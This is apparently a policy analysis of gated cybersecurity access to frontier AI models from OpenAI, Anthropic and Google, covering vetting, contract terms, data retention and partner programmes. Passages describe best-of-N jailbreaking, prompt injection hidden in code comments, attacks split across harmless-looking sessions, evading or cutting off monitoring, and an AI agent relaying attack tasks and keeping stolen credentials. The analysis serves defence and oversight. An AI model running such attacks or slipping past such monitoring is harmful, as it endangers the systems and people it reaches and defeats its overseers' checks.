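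GPT-6 Cyber has a further access requirement within Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, dated 5 November, introduced it as a model that finds exploitable flaws while "staying within the scope that researchers set". *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine could use such an exploit to take full control of the machine.

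OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers and planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks. At the end of November, the model still required separate approval.

### Three routes into Daybreak

**Individuals** can apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. They must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme and pay for an eligible plan. Before OpenAI checks their identity, they must turn on its Advanced Account Security and register at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. OpenAI announced that the key would be required from 1 September, then gave existing users until 1 October.

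The hardware key stores a secret that nobody can copy off the device. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager also resists phishing, but it doesn't satisfy the rule because a user might be able to copy or synchronise it. During registration, the hardware key must also send OpenAI signed information about its model. OpenAI currently rejects two models, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

The rule addresses account takeover, the largest risk in the earlier worked example. Advanced Account Security turns off passwords and codes sent by email or text message, so a thief can no longer sign in with a stolen password. But it also makes account recovery harder. A user who has lost every sign-in method needs a saved recovery key and has to wait 48 hours, and without that key may lose the account permanently. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping a backup hardware key.

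**Organisations** take a separate path, described in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An administrator submits an application form. Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the organisation's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check. After that, OpenAI makes its own assessment and decides which tier, models and users to approve. For Red, the organisation must also enforce single sign-on. For GPT-6 Cyber, the API by default accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has listed, so a thief with a stolen key would also have to get into the customer's network.

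Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, its intended use, the risks, and its ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". To apply the last criterion, OpenAI has to make some of the judgements about who deserves a head start that it had said it was reluctant to make centrally.

**Governments** can apply separately for a version called Government Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Be om Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Norwegian edition of its application form, limits it to lawful defensive work for an approved government mission, a government's own systems, or infrastructure whose protected status a government has confirmed. Contractors and security vendors may use it only for that work. For instance, a defence company couldn't use it to protect its own office network unless that network fell within the approved scope. The terms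 prohibit offensive operations, even for a government.

### One request, from approval to answer

In a hypothetical example, a software company with Blue approval wants GPT-6 Sol to demonstrate a known flaw on an isolated test machine. OpenAI suggests a similar exercise for checking that access works, using a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. Several people have to act before the request gets different treatment:

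1. OpenAI approves the company's API organisation, the account that holds its projects and keys. Every Daybreak setting starts switched off.
2. An owner of that organisation picks a project other than the default one, turns on Blue and saves the change. Someone who owns only the project can't do this. The change can take about 15 minutes to work.
3. A programmer gives the company's software an API key from that project. Keys from the company's other projects don't carry the access.
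4. The software sends a request that names the model, `gpt-6-sol`, and sets `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_blue`.
5. The model answers with fewer refusals than usual. It may still decline to write the exploit and offer a harmless test for the flaw instead.

The company gets the same safeguards as any other customer if it sets the last setting to `standard`, or if it names GPT-6.2 Sol in the request and keeps Blue. If it names GPT-6 Cyber, the request fails, because the company can't use a setting to get a model that OpenAI hasn't approved it for.

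When a request left out the setting, older models applied the highest tier available to the project. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI treats a missing setting as a request for standard safeguards. People who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through a company workspace need the workspace owner to enable Daybreak for their role, and then turn it on themselves before making a request.

Approval alone unlocks nothing here because a company often uses one account for many purposes. The software company might run a public help chatbot alongside its security tools. If approval covered the whole account, anyone using the chatbot could get the access the company was vetted for. The switches also reduce the harm from a stolen key, because it works only for the project it belongs to.

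Anthropic offers similar switches to some customers. In Claude Console, an administrator assigns the tier to a workspace other than the default one and adds the people who need it. Every organisation administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25. If the customer exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator assigns access by role.

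When Anthropic approves a customer on the Pro, Max, Ultra or Team plan, it turns on Defense Access automatically. That is sensible for a lone researcher, but in a Team organisation it gives everyone access at once.

### What no tier permits

Anthropic bans some activities at every access level: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a service unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic), damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. The ban on stated malicious intent will mostly affect careless people, since a careful criminal has no reason to state it. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the ordinary biology filters still apply to a customer with Specialized Access.

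OpenAI forbids cyber abuse, which it defines as compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. This includes dual-use work done with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission given. The application terms give examples such as stealing credentials, copying data out of systems, denial-of-service attacks and helping entities under sanctions. They exempt authorised testing that doesn't enable real harm.

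A customer could get different answers under the two approaches. For example, an online shop might hire a tester to find out whether its website would survive a flood of traffic. Anthropic's list bans denial-of-service attacks in every tier, with no stated exception for the owner's consent. OpenAI's terms might allow the test if the owner had authorised it and it did no harm.

Much therefore depends on whether the customer has permission, which a model can't detect. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone authorises each test in advance. OpenAI limits customers to authorised work and makes them responsible for everything that happens under their approved credentials. Both providers mostly have to trust the customer about any particular test, unless their monitoring turns up a problem.

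A ban in the terms doesn't guarantee a refusal either, as Helton found with ransomware.

### What the documents prove, and their cost to privacy

Anthropic publishes fairly exact lists of what it accepts, while OpenAI describes its requirements more broadly and leaves itself more discretion:

| Evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Physical photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie | Identity check for individuals; government ID for the person who submits the organisation form |
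| Business registration | Legal name, address and registration number | Business information and Persona's check |
| Professional certificates | Can support a Red Team application | The overview names none; OpenAI may ask about security capabilities |
| Accreditation of the firm | Can be enough evidence for a testing firm | The overview names none |
| Past work | CVE credits, publications, test reports or client references | The overview asks about planned work and "trust information" |

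A published list of requirements helps applicants prepare and makes it easier to argue that a rejection was a mistake. Fraudsters can also use it to learn exactly what to obtain. OpenAI's broader criteria are harder to game, but they also make a rejection harder to contest. If an individual fails OpenAI's identity check, the company won't explain the checks behind the result, and its support staff can't overturn it.

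Honest people also have reason to object to identity checks, especially when an outside firm such as Persona handles them, because applicants then have to trust a company they didn't choose. If their data leaks, they can't change their face or date of birth as they could a password. Wybitul's warning about tying real names to questions applies here too, since questions about breaking into systems could look incriminating out of context.

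Verification is a heavier burden for independent researchers than for company employees. One administrator can go through the process for a whole team at a company, while independent researchers have to show their own documents. Some of them work under pseudonyms or in countries where security research is legally suspect, so they have more to lose if those documents leak.

OpenAI replies that it needs verification to assess requests responsibly, and that asking for more identification lets it offer powerful tools to a wider group of defenders. People who don't want to show ID can keep using the public models with standard safeguards. This is a reasonable case for checking identity, at least for tools that can write working attacks. But the reply leaves out why an outside firm should hold the documents, and for how long. The answer needs to include specific terms, such as a deletion date and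 a ban on other uses.

OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users after a technical fault in its verification process, and acknowledged the error was its own. Those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

The hardware key is much easier to defend on privacy grounds. It protects the account after approval and only has to reveal what model of key it is, not who owns it.

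### Google's programme and the cloud companies

Google runs a comparable programme, which Flynn (2026) announced on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* as a "limited access program for governments and trusted partners". Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies among the defenders Google wants to reach first. Some partners get Gemini models for cybersecurity and CodeMender, an AI agent that finds and repairs flaws in code.

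Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google runs background checks on their security history and record of ethical conduct. It requires phishing-resistant sign-ins and lets partners give access only to their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams. Partners must track how employees use the models and may not share or resell access. Permitted work includes malware analysis, reverse engineering and authorised attack simulations.

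Fairwind resembles Anthropic's original Glasswing more than it resembles the current Cyber Verification Program. Google publishes no access tiers for it, and its requirements are written for organisations, with no way for individual researchers to apply on their own.

Google has also begun to separate public and gated versions of its models. On 1 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the new model would go first to a select group of defenders in Fairwind. According to Shao, these defenders get Argon without its cybersecurity guardrails, though Google's terms still restrict what they may do with it. On 10 November, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). Carbon for Cyber, a version with stronger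 cybersecurity skills, remains more restricted. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* describes an early-access offer for Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and operators of critical infrastructure.

Amazon and Microsoft carry other developers' gated models on their cloud services but don't decide who gets access. A customer who wants Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock still needs OpenAI's approval. Bedrock also offers a narrower choice of models, with GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red. Microsoft's customers link their cloud subscription to Anthropic's Verification Portal and apply there.

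Even after approval, a customer's access can depend on the cloud service. Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of safety alerts that Anthropic normally requires, so only organisations with an exemption from its data retention rules can use the Cyber Verification Program there. On the cloud services that offer Mythos, access starts about five business days after approval.

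## What does an approved customer agree to, and how is its use monitored?

An approved customer also accepts a contract, which determines who pays if someone misuses the access. OpenAI's version is an addendum in the application form, under the programme's earlier name, Trusted Access for Cyber. The addendum and the customer's answers on the form become part of the customer's main agreement with OpenAI. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Amazon Bedrock have a different main agreement but accept the same addendum.

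### The application as a promise

In Clause 1, the customer company gives a warranty, a contractual promise, that the answers in its application are "true and correct in all respects". Even an honest mistake can break that promise. The person who signs the form declares only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable checks.

The customer must also keep its answers up to date. One sentence of the clause limits this duty to "material changes", which presumably include a new owner or a new line of work. But under the next sentence, failing to give written notice of any change is a breach, so a cautious firm will report small changes too.

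Either failure counts as a material breach, one serious enough that the other side can usually end the contract and claim damages. It breaches the main agreement as well as the addendum, so a testing firm that exaggerated its experience to get into Daybreak Red could also lose its ordinary OpenAI service, including any product it had built on the public models.

Clause 2 limits access to "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes" and to the customer's own personnel. Clause 3 bans the cyber abuse described earlier. A request can break both clauses even if it gets past the filters and the model answers it.

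### If a key leaks

Clause 4 covers the approved credentials, which are the organisation's ID, its API keys and the IDs of its approved users. The customer may give access only to staff who need it. The customer may not share the credentials with outsiders, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell access to the model's capabilities.

In a hypothetical example, an employee at a 12-person firm with Red approval accidentally publishes an API key, and a thief uses it to break into a hospital's network. The firm must tell OpenAI as soon as it knows or has reason to suspect that the key was stolen. The addendum makes the firm responsible for everything that happens under its credentials, including what the thief did.

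Under clause 5, OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services or its business. It could suspend the firm, end its access without a refund, demand more documents, set new conditions or go to court. The clause sets no notice period, and OpenAI doesn't have to give reasons or hear an appeal.

Under clause 6, if the hospital sued OpenAI and won $3 million, the firm would have to indemnify OpenAI by paying the $3 million and OpenAI's reasonable legal fees. This applies to any use of the credentials that violates the addendum, even if the firm wasn't careless. The firm might argue that a thief who never accepted the addendum can't violate it, but that would be difficult to argue because the firm is responsible for all activity under its credentials.

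Business contracts often cap what a customer can owe, for instance at one year's fees. With that cap, if the firm paid OpenAI $60,000 a year, it would owe at most $60,000. Clause 6 removes the customer's cap for anything under the addendum, so the firm could owe the full $3 million. The only exception is for government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause. Any cap on OpenAI's own liability stays in place.

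Making the customer pay makes sense because only the customer can keep its keys safe. But a firm with 12 employees probably couldn't pay $3 million, so removing the cap would do little for OpenAI or the hospital in this case. Removing it mainly discourages careful small firms from applying, while a large bank could afford the risk.

The addendum also doesn't reduce the penalties for a firm that reports misuse promptly. A firm must report any use outside the approved purposes, including by its own employees, yet it still faces suspension and unlimited liability even if it reports within the hour. Hiding the leak would be a further breach, but a manager who fears the penalties might still be tempted to do so, which would delay OpenAI in learning of the theft.

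### Anthropic's published terms

Anthropic publishes less about what its approved customers agree to. Its *Service Specific Terms* let it suspend, change or end a verification programme, or one customer's access to it, "with notice, if any" as the programme's own terms provide. Applicants see those programme terms before they join. The public terms contain no indemnity or unlimited liability specific to these programmes, but the programme terms may.

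In its guide to the Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic also reserves "sole discretion" to narrow or withdraw access, but only if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's clause 5 doesn't require a violation. The difference may be small in practice, since Anthropic decides what counts as a violation and can end the whole programme without one.

Anthropic's public terms are more specific about data. They let the company designate some models as "Covered Models" and then store and review customers' inputs and outputs, even for customers it had promised zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines such a model as a substantial step up in capability that creates "elevated risk if misused". It lists all three versions of Mythos and all three of Fable as covered since June.

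Because Fable is a covered model, the data retention rule also applies to businesses that never asked for gated access. For verified security customers, Anthropic by default stores data from their use of every model in the programme, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which aren't covered models. An organisation exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can use the whole programme without having its data retained, but only for internal work.

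### From a flag to a human reader

Filters check each request as it arrives, and a second layer of monitoring looks for patterns in stored requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes how this has worked since 9 June:

1. Anthropic stores the prompts and answers for 30 days.
2. Automated systems search them for signs of harm.
3. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can read it. Anthropic's other staff can't.
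4. A log records each time a reviewer opens a conversation, and reviewers can't alter or suppress the entry.
5. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and see a log of who has viewed their data. These controls limit casual snooping, but the customer still has to trust Anthropic with a month of its work, which for a security team may include its source code and a list of unfixed flaws.

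Similarly, OpenAI by default keeps abuse monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. The addendum has no retention clause.

### Why zero data retention gets in the way

Under zero data retention, the provider checks each request, answers it and then discards the text. Checking each request works against an attacker who asks for something plainly forbidden, but some attacks are visible only across many requests.

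Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation had a 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sent 500 would have a 92% chance of at least one success. A provider could catch the crudest version of this attack without storing any text, by counting each account's refused requests.

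Counting refusals won't catch an intruder whose requests each look harmless. An intruder might ask in one session how to list the machines on a network, in another how a backup system stores passwords, and in a third how to compress a large folder. An administrator might ask all three in an ordinary week. The provider has to compare sessions, and possibly accounts, to see that the requests concern the same victim.

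*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Stolen accounts create a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some attempted misuse has involved credentials stolen from business customers, which are hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal behaviour. Such monitoring requires some record of how an account normally behaves.

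Many of the businesses that rely on zero retention do so because they have promised their clients confidentiality or would otherwise have to notify them of every new company that holds their data. Most of the businesses Anthropic consulted understood the case for retention, but many still had difficulty using models that required it.

### Data in the customer's own cloud

In September, after consulting more than 100 customers, Anthropic proposed a solution called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). It moves the stored prompts and answers from Anthropic to the customer's own cloud account. The customer holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit log. Anthropic's automated monitoring can still scan a rolling window of the traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials.

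When the monitoring finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can fetch the report from storage or send it to the system that collects the team's other alerts. The team then checks its own records to see what happened. No one at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations.

EFS came into use only recently and is not available to everyone. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The next day, *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026) described how EFS was reaching its first customers. Pogorelec calls the launch a public beta and reports that eligible organisations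 will receive instructions on how to start. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let some customers use Fable with zero retention for their internal applications, an arrangement it can withdraw.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the alert queue "is now yours to staff". A large bank has people to handle the alerts, but a software company with two security engineers may not.

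The beta label may also limit how much a customer can recover if something goes wrong. Anthropic's terms cap its liability for beta services at $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past 12 months, whichever is less. If that cap applies to EFS, a company whose stolen key went unnoticed could recover at most $1,000 from Anthropic for the failure.

EFS works well for catching a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to know about both, but less well when the customer itself is dishonest, because the customer receives the alert. Anthropic's filters also check each request and can block it, but they are weak against an attack spread over many harmless-looking steps. A dishonest customer might also try to cut off the monitoring or alter the stored records, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement how it would prevent this.

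### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed the company's own solution, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. As in EFS, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

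The main difference is that OpenAI also receives a limited signal. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets its category and severity but none of the content. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, which makes it harder for a dishonest customer to ignore an alert about itself.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero retention |
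|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls |
| What the customer receives | A report without prompts or answers | The full alert |
| What the provider's staff receive | No content | Category and severity, no content |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer, who may share evidence with OpenAI |
| Status in late November 2026 | Public beta | Documented option for approved API customers |

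In August OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start a wider rollout in September. By November its API documentation included the system as an option, with a set-up guide and a technical paper. Customers can therefore adopt it now, but its availability doesn't show how many have. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how much safety is lost when the provider's staff can't read the flagged text.

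OpenAI's promise of zero retention also has exceptions. Images that may show child sexual abuse always go to manual review. OpenAI can also tell a particular customer in writing, in advance, that a model is no longer eligible for zero retention. It may then use one of two alternatives:

- Under "Private Retention", OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff can't review it unless the law requires them to.
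- Under "Safety Retention", which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff can read content that the automated systems have flagged.

The two companies therefore differ less than they appeared to in August. Anthropic stores data from its strongest models by default but makes exceptions for some customers. OpenAI offers zero retention to approved customers, though it can make exceptions and retain some of those customers' data. A company that needs certainty should ask which exceptions apply to it and how much warning it would get.

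Encryption can stop employees from opening stored files, but the automated monitoring system needs access to the readable text to assess it. The customer still relies on the provider to keep people out of that system and to send only the promised signal.

### How the sales channel changes the rules

Businesses often buy AI models through a cloud company whose security they have already approved. The choice of channel affects where the data stays, who runs the monitoring and sometimes whether a customer can use gated access at all. For Anthropic's covered models, the main differences are:

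| Channel | Where retained data stays by default | What a zero-retention customer has to do | EFS in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | With Anthropic | Turn on retention for a workspace | Public beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | With Anthropic | Turn on retention for a workspace | Public beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | In Amazon's cloud | Turn on retention in Bedrock | Public beta, with safeguards run by Amazon |
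| Google Cloud Agent Platform | In Google's cloud | Turn on retention and share data with Anthropic | Public beta, with safeguards run by Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not specified | Use a separate Azure subscription | Planned |

Anthropic handles the retained data in Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon keeps it in Bedrock. Cautious customers choose Bedrock for this separation from Anthropic, but the lack of human review there has kept most of them out of the Cyber Verification Program. EFS should remove this obstacle because it doesn't require Anthropic's staff to review anything. It is now available in Bedrock, but Anthropic still tells most Bedrock customers in its guide to the programme to wait for it.

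On Google Cloud, a company approved by Anthropic still needs an administrator to set up each project. The administrator links the project in Anthropic's portal, turns on the tier and accepts Google's safety addendum. They then turn on data sharing by setting `dataSharingEnabledProvider` to `ANTHROPIC`, separately for each combination of model and location the company uses.

Accepting Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* counts as instructing Google to store data, regardless of the customer's earlier choices. An engineer who accepts the terms for one project could therefore reverse the legal department's decision to choose zero retention for that project. Companies may want to restrict who can accept the terms.

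Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud, which seems to conflict with the data being shared with Anthropic. Both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers examine the data there. Under its ordinary terms, Anthropic has no access to customers' content on Bedrock or Google Cloud, except for covered models.

### What the four vendors log

Ansari, a researcher at the University of Chester, compared the records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon keep, examining Amazon in less detail. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods of governing AI models while people use them, including identifying customers and tracing their requests, which all four vendors do in some form.

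OpenAI's default retention period was 30 days. Google's was 90 days, or 60 for models under its safety addendum, including Mythos and Fable. Google Cloud itself, however, gives "up to 30 days" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The 60-day and 30-day figures may describe different logs, one for Google's own monitoring and one for Anthropic's. A customer with strict deletion rules should ask Google which applies, because its data could be kept for 60 days rather than 30. Ansari's copies of the vendors' documentation date from May, so some of the rules may also have changed.

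Customers have to turn on some useful logs themselves. Google Cloud always records administrative changes, but it records who accessed data only if the customer turns that log on. Google can also save the full requests and responses for other companies' models in a database the customer owns, but only if the customer sends its requests to a specific region. If a key leaks while these logs are off, the customer may not be able to find out what the thief did.

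Ansari rates customer identification and tracing as "currently deployable", which means only that a commercial version exists. Ansari also considers 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of skill with four roles, such as an ordinary user or a company that runs the model for others. Tracing was adequate against two, partly effective against two, inadequate against two and not applicable to the other six. None of the 20 methods in the study was adequate against a state that runs the model for others, so logs help most against less capable misusers.

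### Acting fast and getting it wrong

Providers have a clear reason to keep broad discretion to block accounts. Someone who steals a key to a model that writes working exploits can do serious harm in an afternoon, so a provider can't give 30 days' notice before it blocks the account. It may also have to act on suspicion, and if it explains the block in detail, a real attacker could learn how to avoid the next alert.

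The objection is that the provider will often be wrong. In the earlier worked example, the checks approved 9,405 honest applicants and 10 ill-intentioned ones. Suppose monitoring flags 90% of the ill-intentioned customers and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 9 ill-intentioned customers and 94 honest ones, so about 91% of the flagged customers would be honest. These rates are invented, but the pattern is the same as with rejected applicants, most of whom were also honest.

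Mistakes unrelated to monitoring have already happened, such as the technical fault that cut off some Daybreak Blue users' access. A testing firm that lost access for a few weeks in the middle of a contract could lose the client. In many legal systems, a company is expected to use its contractual discretion in good faith, but few small firms could afford to sue OpenAI over lost access.

Customers have some recourse. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again, and OpenAI describes an appeals process for Private Safety Processing in which customers can submit evidence from their own records. But neither OpenAI's addendum nor Anthropic's public terms promise a decision by a certain date, or a refund for a customer who turns out to be innocent.

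The need for speed justifies suspending an account immediately, but not permanently without reasons or review. A provider could block the account at once, name the general type of violation within a few days and have someone new review the case. It could also restore the liability cap for customers who had the required security controls and reported a leak promptly. None of this would delay the response to an attack, and restoring the cap would encourage customers to report leaks sooner.

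The providers already accept notice periods when there is no emergency. Google gives 30 days' notice before applying its safety addendum to a generally available feature, and OpenAI promises written notice before ending a customer's zero data retention.

Privacy protections make appeals harder. When Anthropic's reviewers can read a flagged conversation, they can clear an obvious false alarm without contacting the customer. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI sees only a category and a severity, so the customer may have to hand over the conversation to show that its use was allowed. A security firm that has promised its client secrecy would first need the client's permission to share it.

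## How can a firm sell a model's results without giving customers the model?

A security firm that passes Anthropic's or OpenAI's vetting needs further approval before it can use the gated model for clients, for example to test a bank's network. By default, both companies approve only internal use, which means work on the firm's own code, products and systems. Anthropic also counts bug bounty research as internal if the researcher does it independently and not for a client. OpenAI's definition of internal work excludes "externally offered security services".

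With that approval, the firm becomes an intermediary. It keeps the account, the API keys and the contract with the provider, and its client receives a result, such as a list of flaws or a patch. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) states that access to the models "remains with the approved partner and is not transferred directly to the customer".

When a firm sells only the model's results, its clients don't have to go through the provider's vetting. A small clinic with no security staff could never qualify for Red Team Access, but it can hire a firm that does. The provider has one well-documented firm to monitor instead of hundreds of clients, though it relies on that firm to find out who the clients are and to keep them away from the model.

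### Anthropic's three categories

Anthropic sorts external uses by how much control the end customer has over the model:

- In a managed service, the intermediary's staff use the model and send the customer only finished work that they have reviewed. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
- In a constrained product, the customer uses software that runs the model for a defensive task, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't list review by the intermediary's staff as a requirement.
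- An unconstrained product is anything else, such as a chat window in which customers write their own prompts. Anthropic isn't accepting applications for these yet.

Raw output is what the model produces before anyone edits or filters it. In a penetration test, it might include failed attempts, notes on how to get past a login and a working exploit. The finished report might only name the flaw and explain how to fix it.

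Anthropic accepts constrained products only for Defense Access, and only with data retention turned on. A company with Red Team Access therefore can't sell software that uses those permissions to run break-in tests automatically, though it can apply to have its staff run the tests as a managed service. This distinction is sensible because a tester may notice that the model has strayed outside the agreed network, while nobody may be watching an automated product.

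A firm can apply only if it already has approval for internal use. An administrator registers the offering in Anthropic's Verification Portal. For a managed service, the firm explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. For a constrained product, it explains what the product does, who uses it and how. In both cases, it names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and the firm can't edit or withdraw the application in the meantime.

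Each offering needs its own approval. A firm with an approved testing service must apply again to sell a product that sorts security alerts. Anthropic can remove a firm from the whole programme for serving customers without approval. Separate approvals make sense because the same firm might review every test report carefully and also sell a product that lets customers type whatever they like. They are more of a nuisance for small firms that often adjust their services, because Anthropic doesn't explain in its guide how much an approved service can change before it counts as a new one.

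The firm must also accept the Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic's guide doesn't include the addendum's text, so a firm can't learn there whether its liability would be capped or what terms it would have to put in its customers' contracts. Both could affect its prices considerably.

### OpenAI's two partner routes

OpenAI launched its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program in June with GPT-5.5, according to the technology news site ITPro. In August it announced 16 large partners, including the consultancies Accenture and KPMG and the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop.

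OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two ways for partners to take part. A product integration puts the model inside a tool that customers already use, with "bounded product workflows and curated outputs". In a managed service, the partner's trained staff remain "hands-on-keyboard" and the customer receives the outcome. These resemble Anthropic's constrained products and managed services. Like Anthropic, OpenAI currently has no route for a product that gives customers unrestricted use of the gated model.

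Any customer in Anthropic's programme can register an offering online, while OpenAI asks firms to submit an interest form and contacts those whose plans seem a good fit. Its engineers then help the partner build and test the offering before launch. Submitting the form doesn't guarantee a place, access to a model or a launch date. OpenAI is more involved in each offering, but a small firm without an existing relationship with OpenAI may find it harder to join.

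OpenAI also leaves more to individual negotiation. Partners can use Daybreak Blue or Red, depending on the work. Cisco, for example, is trying both in scanners that look for hidden threats in AI agents' add-ons, so OpenAI seems more open than Anthropic to putting its higher tier inside a product. OpenAI's safeguards vary with the engagement and "can include" identity checks, an agreed testing scope, logs, monitoring and human oversight. A customer therefore has to ask the partner which ones apply.

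### Why a patch is safer than a prompt

In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sells results because it believes direct access carries the greatest risk, since a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. In its view, the risk is much lower if the user can only receive a particular kind of output, such as a patch or an alert. In Anthropic's example, a repair tool returns a list of suggested patches, and the user has nowhere to type a request for an exploit.

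Giving customers only a "scan" button should protect well against ordinary jailbreaks, because they can't reword a refused request or ask a follow-up question. The best-of-N attack described earlier, for example, requires a prompt that the attacker can vary hundreds of times.

The customer still supplies the code, logs or documents that the model reads. A malicious customer could hide instructions to the model in a code comment, a technique called prompt injection. The product's designer can limit the damage by restricting the output. For example, if the product returns only patches in a fixed format, hidden instructions are much less likely to produce a usable exploit. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its task, but it doesn't describe them in the announcement.

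A finished finding can also help an attacker without any trickery, because it shows where the flaw is, which may be the hardest thing to discover. Even a patch reveals this, since anyone can compare the code before and after to see what changed. TrendAI, one of OpenAI's partners, uses the models to study patches this way to protect customers who haven't installed the patches yet, but attackers can do the same.

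Turning a known flaw into an attack may then take little effort. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* cites Anthropic's figure that Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit on its first attempt in more than 83% of cases. An attacker would need a similarly capable model without the safeguards, but defenders have to assume that some attackers will get one.

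The danger of a finding depends largely on whose software it concerns. A flaw in a hospital's own booking system mostly endangers that hospital, but a flaw in a free software library used by thousands of organisations endangers all of them until they install a fix. Anthropic explained in its first update on Glasswing that, for this reason, the industry usually waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available.

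A dishonest subscriber to a scanning product could learn of a flaw in shared software, tell no one and exploit it. Hiding the model's raw output wouldn't prevent this, because the product is meant to tell subscribers about flaws. An intermediary could reduce the danger by reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers at the same time as it tells the subscriber.

### If the client lies about the target

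A client might also ask for a test of a system that belongs to someone else. If the testing firm believed the client had the right to test it, the firm would break into the victim's network and give the client a report explaining how to repeat the attack.

Anthropic wants confirmation of authority from in-house and government red teams but doesn't list it among the evidence it wants from testing firms, even though testing firms are the ones that work on other people's systems. The programme terms may cover this. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test, but this rule doesn't help a firm recognise a forged permission.

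A careful firm can check for itself by asking the client to add a random code to its internet domain's records, which only someone who controls the domain can do. It can also phone the organisation on a publicly listed number and ask for the person who signed the authorisation. Ownership of source code is harder to check, because a stolen copy looks the same as the original.

In a managed service, staff may notice signs that a network doesn't belong to the client, such as another company's name appearing throughout it. A constrained product may have no one watching for such signs, so it needs an automatic check.

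A firm that fails to spot a client's forged authorisation could have to pay heavily, because the indemnity in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay edition of the application form, has no exception for a customer who was deceived. The firm could demand the money from the client, but such a client will probably be hard to find.

### A hospital wants its software tested

A hypothetical hospital has written its own appointment-booking system and wants to know whether an intruder could use it to reach patient records.

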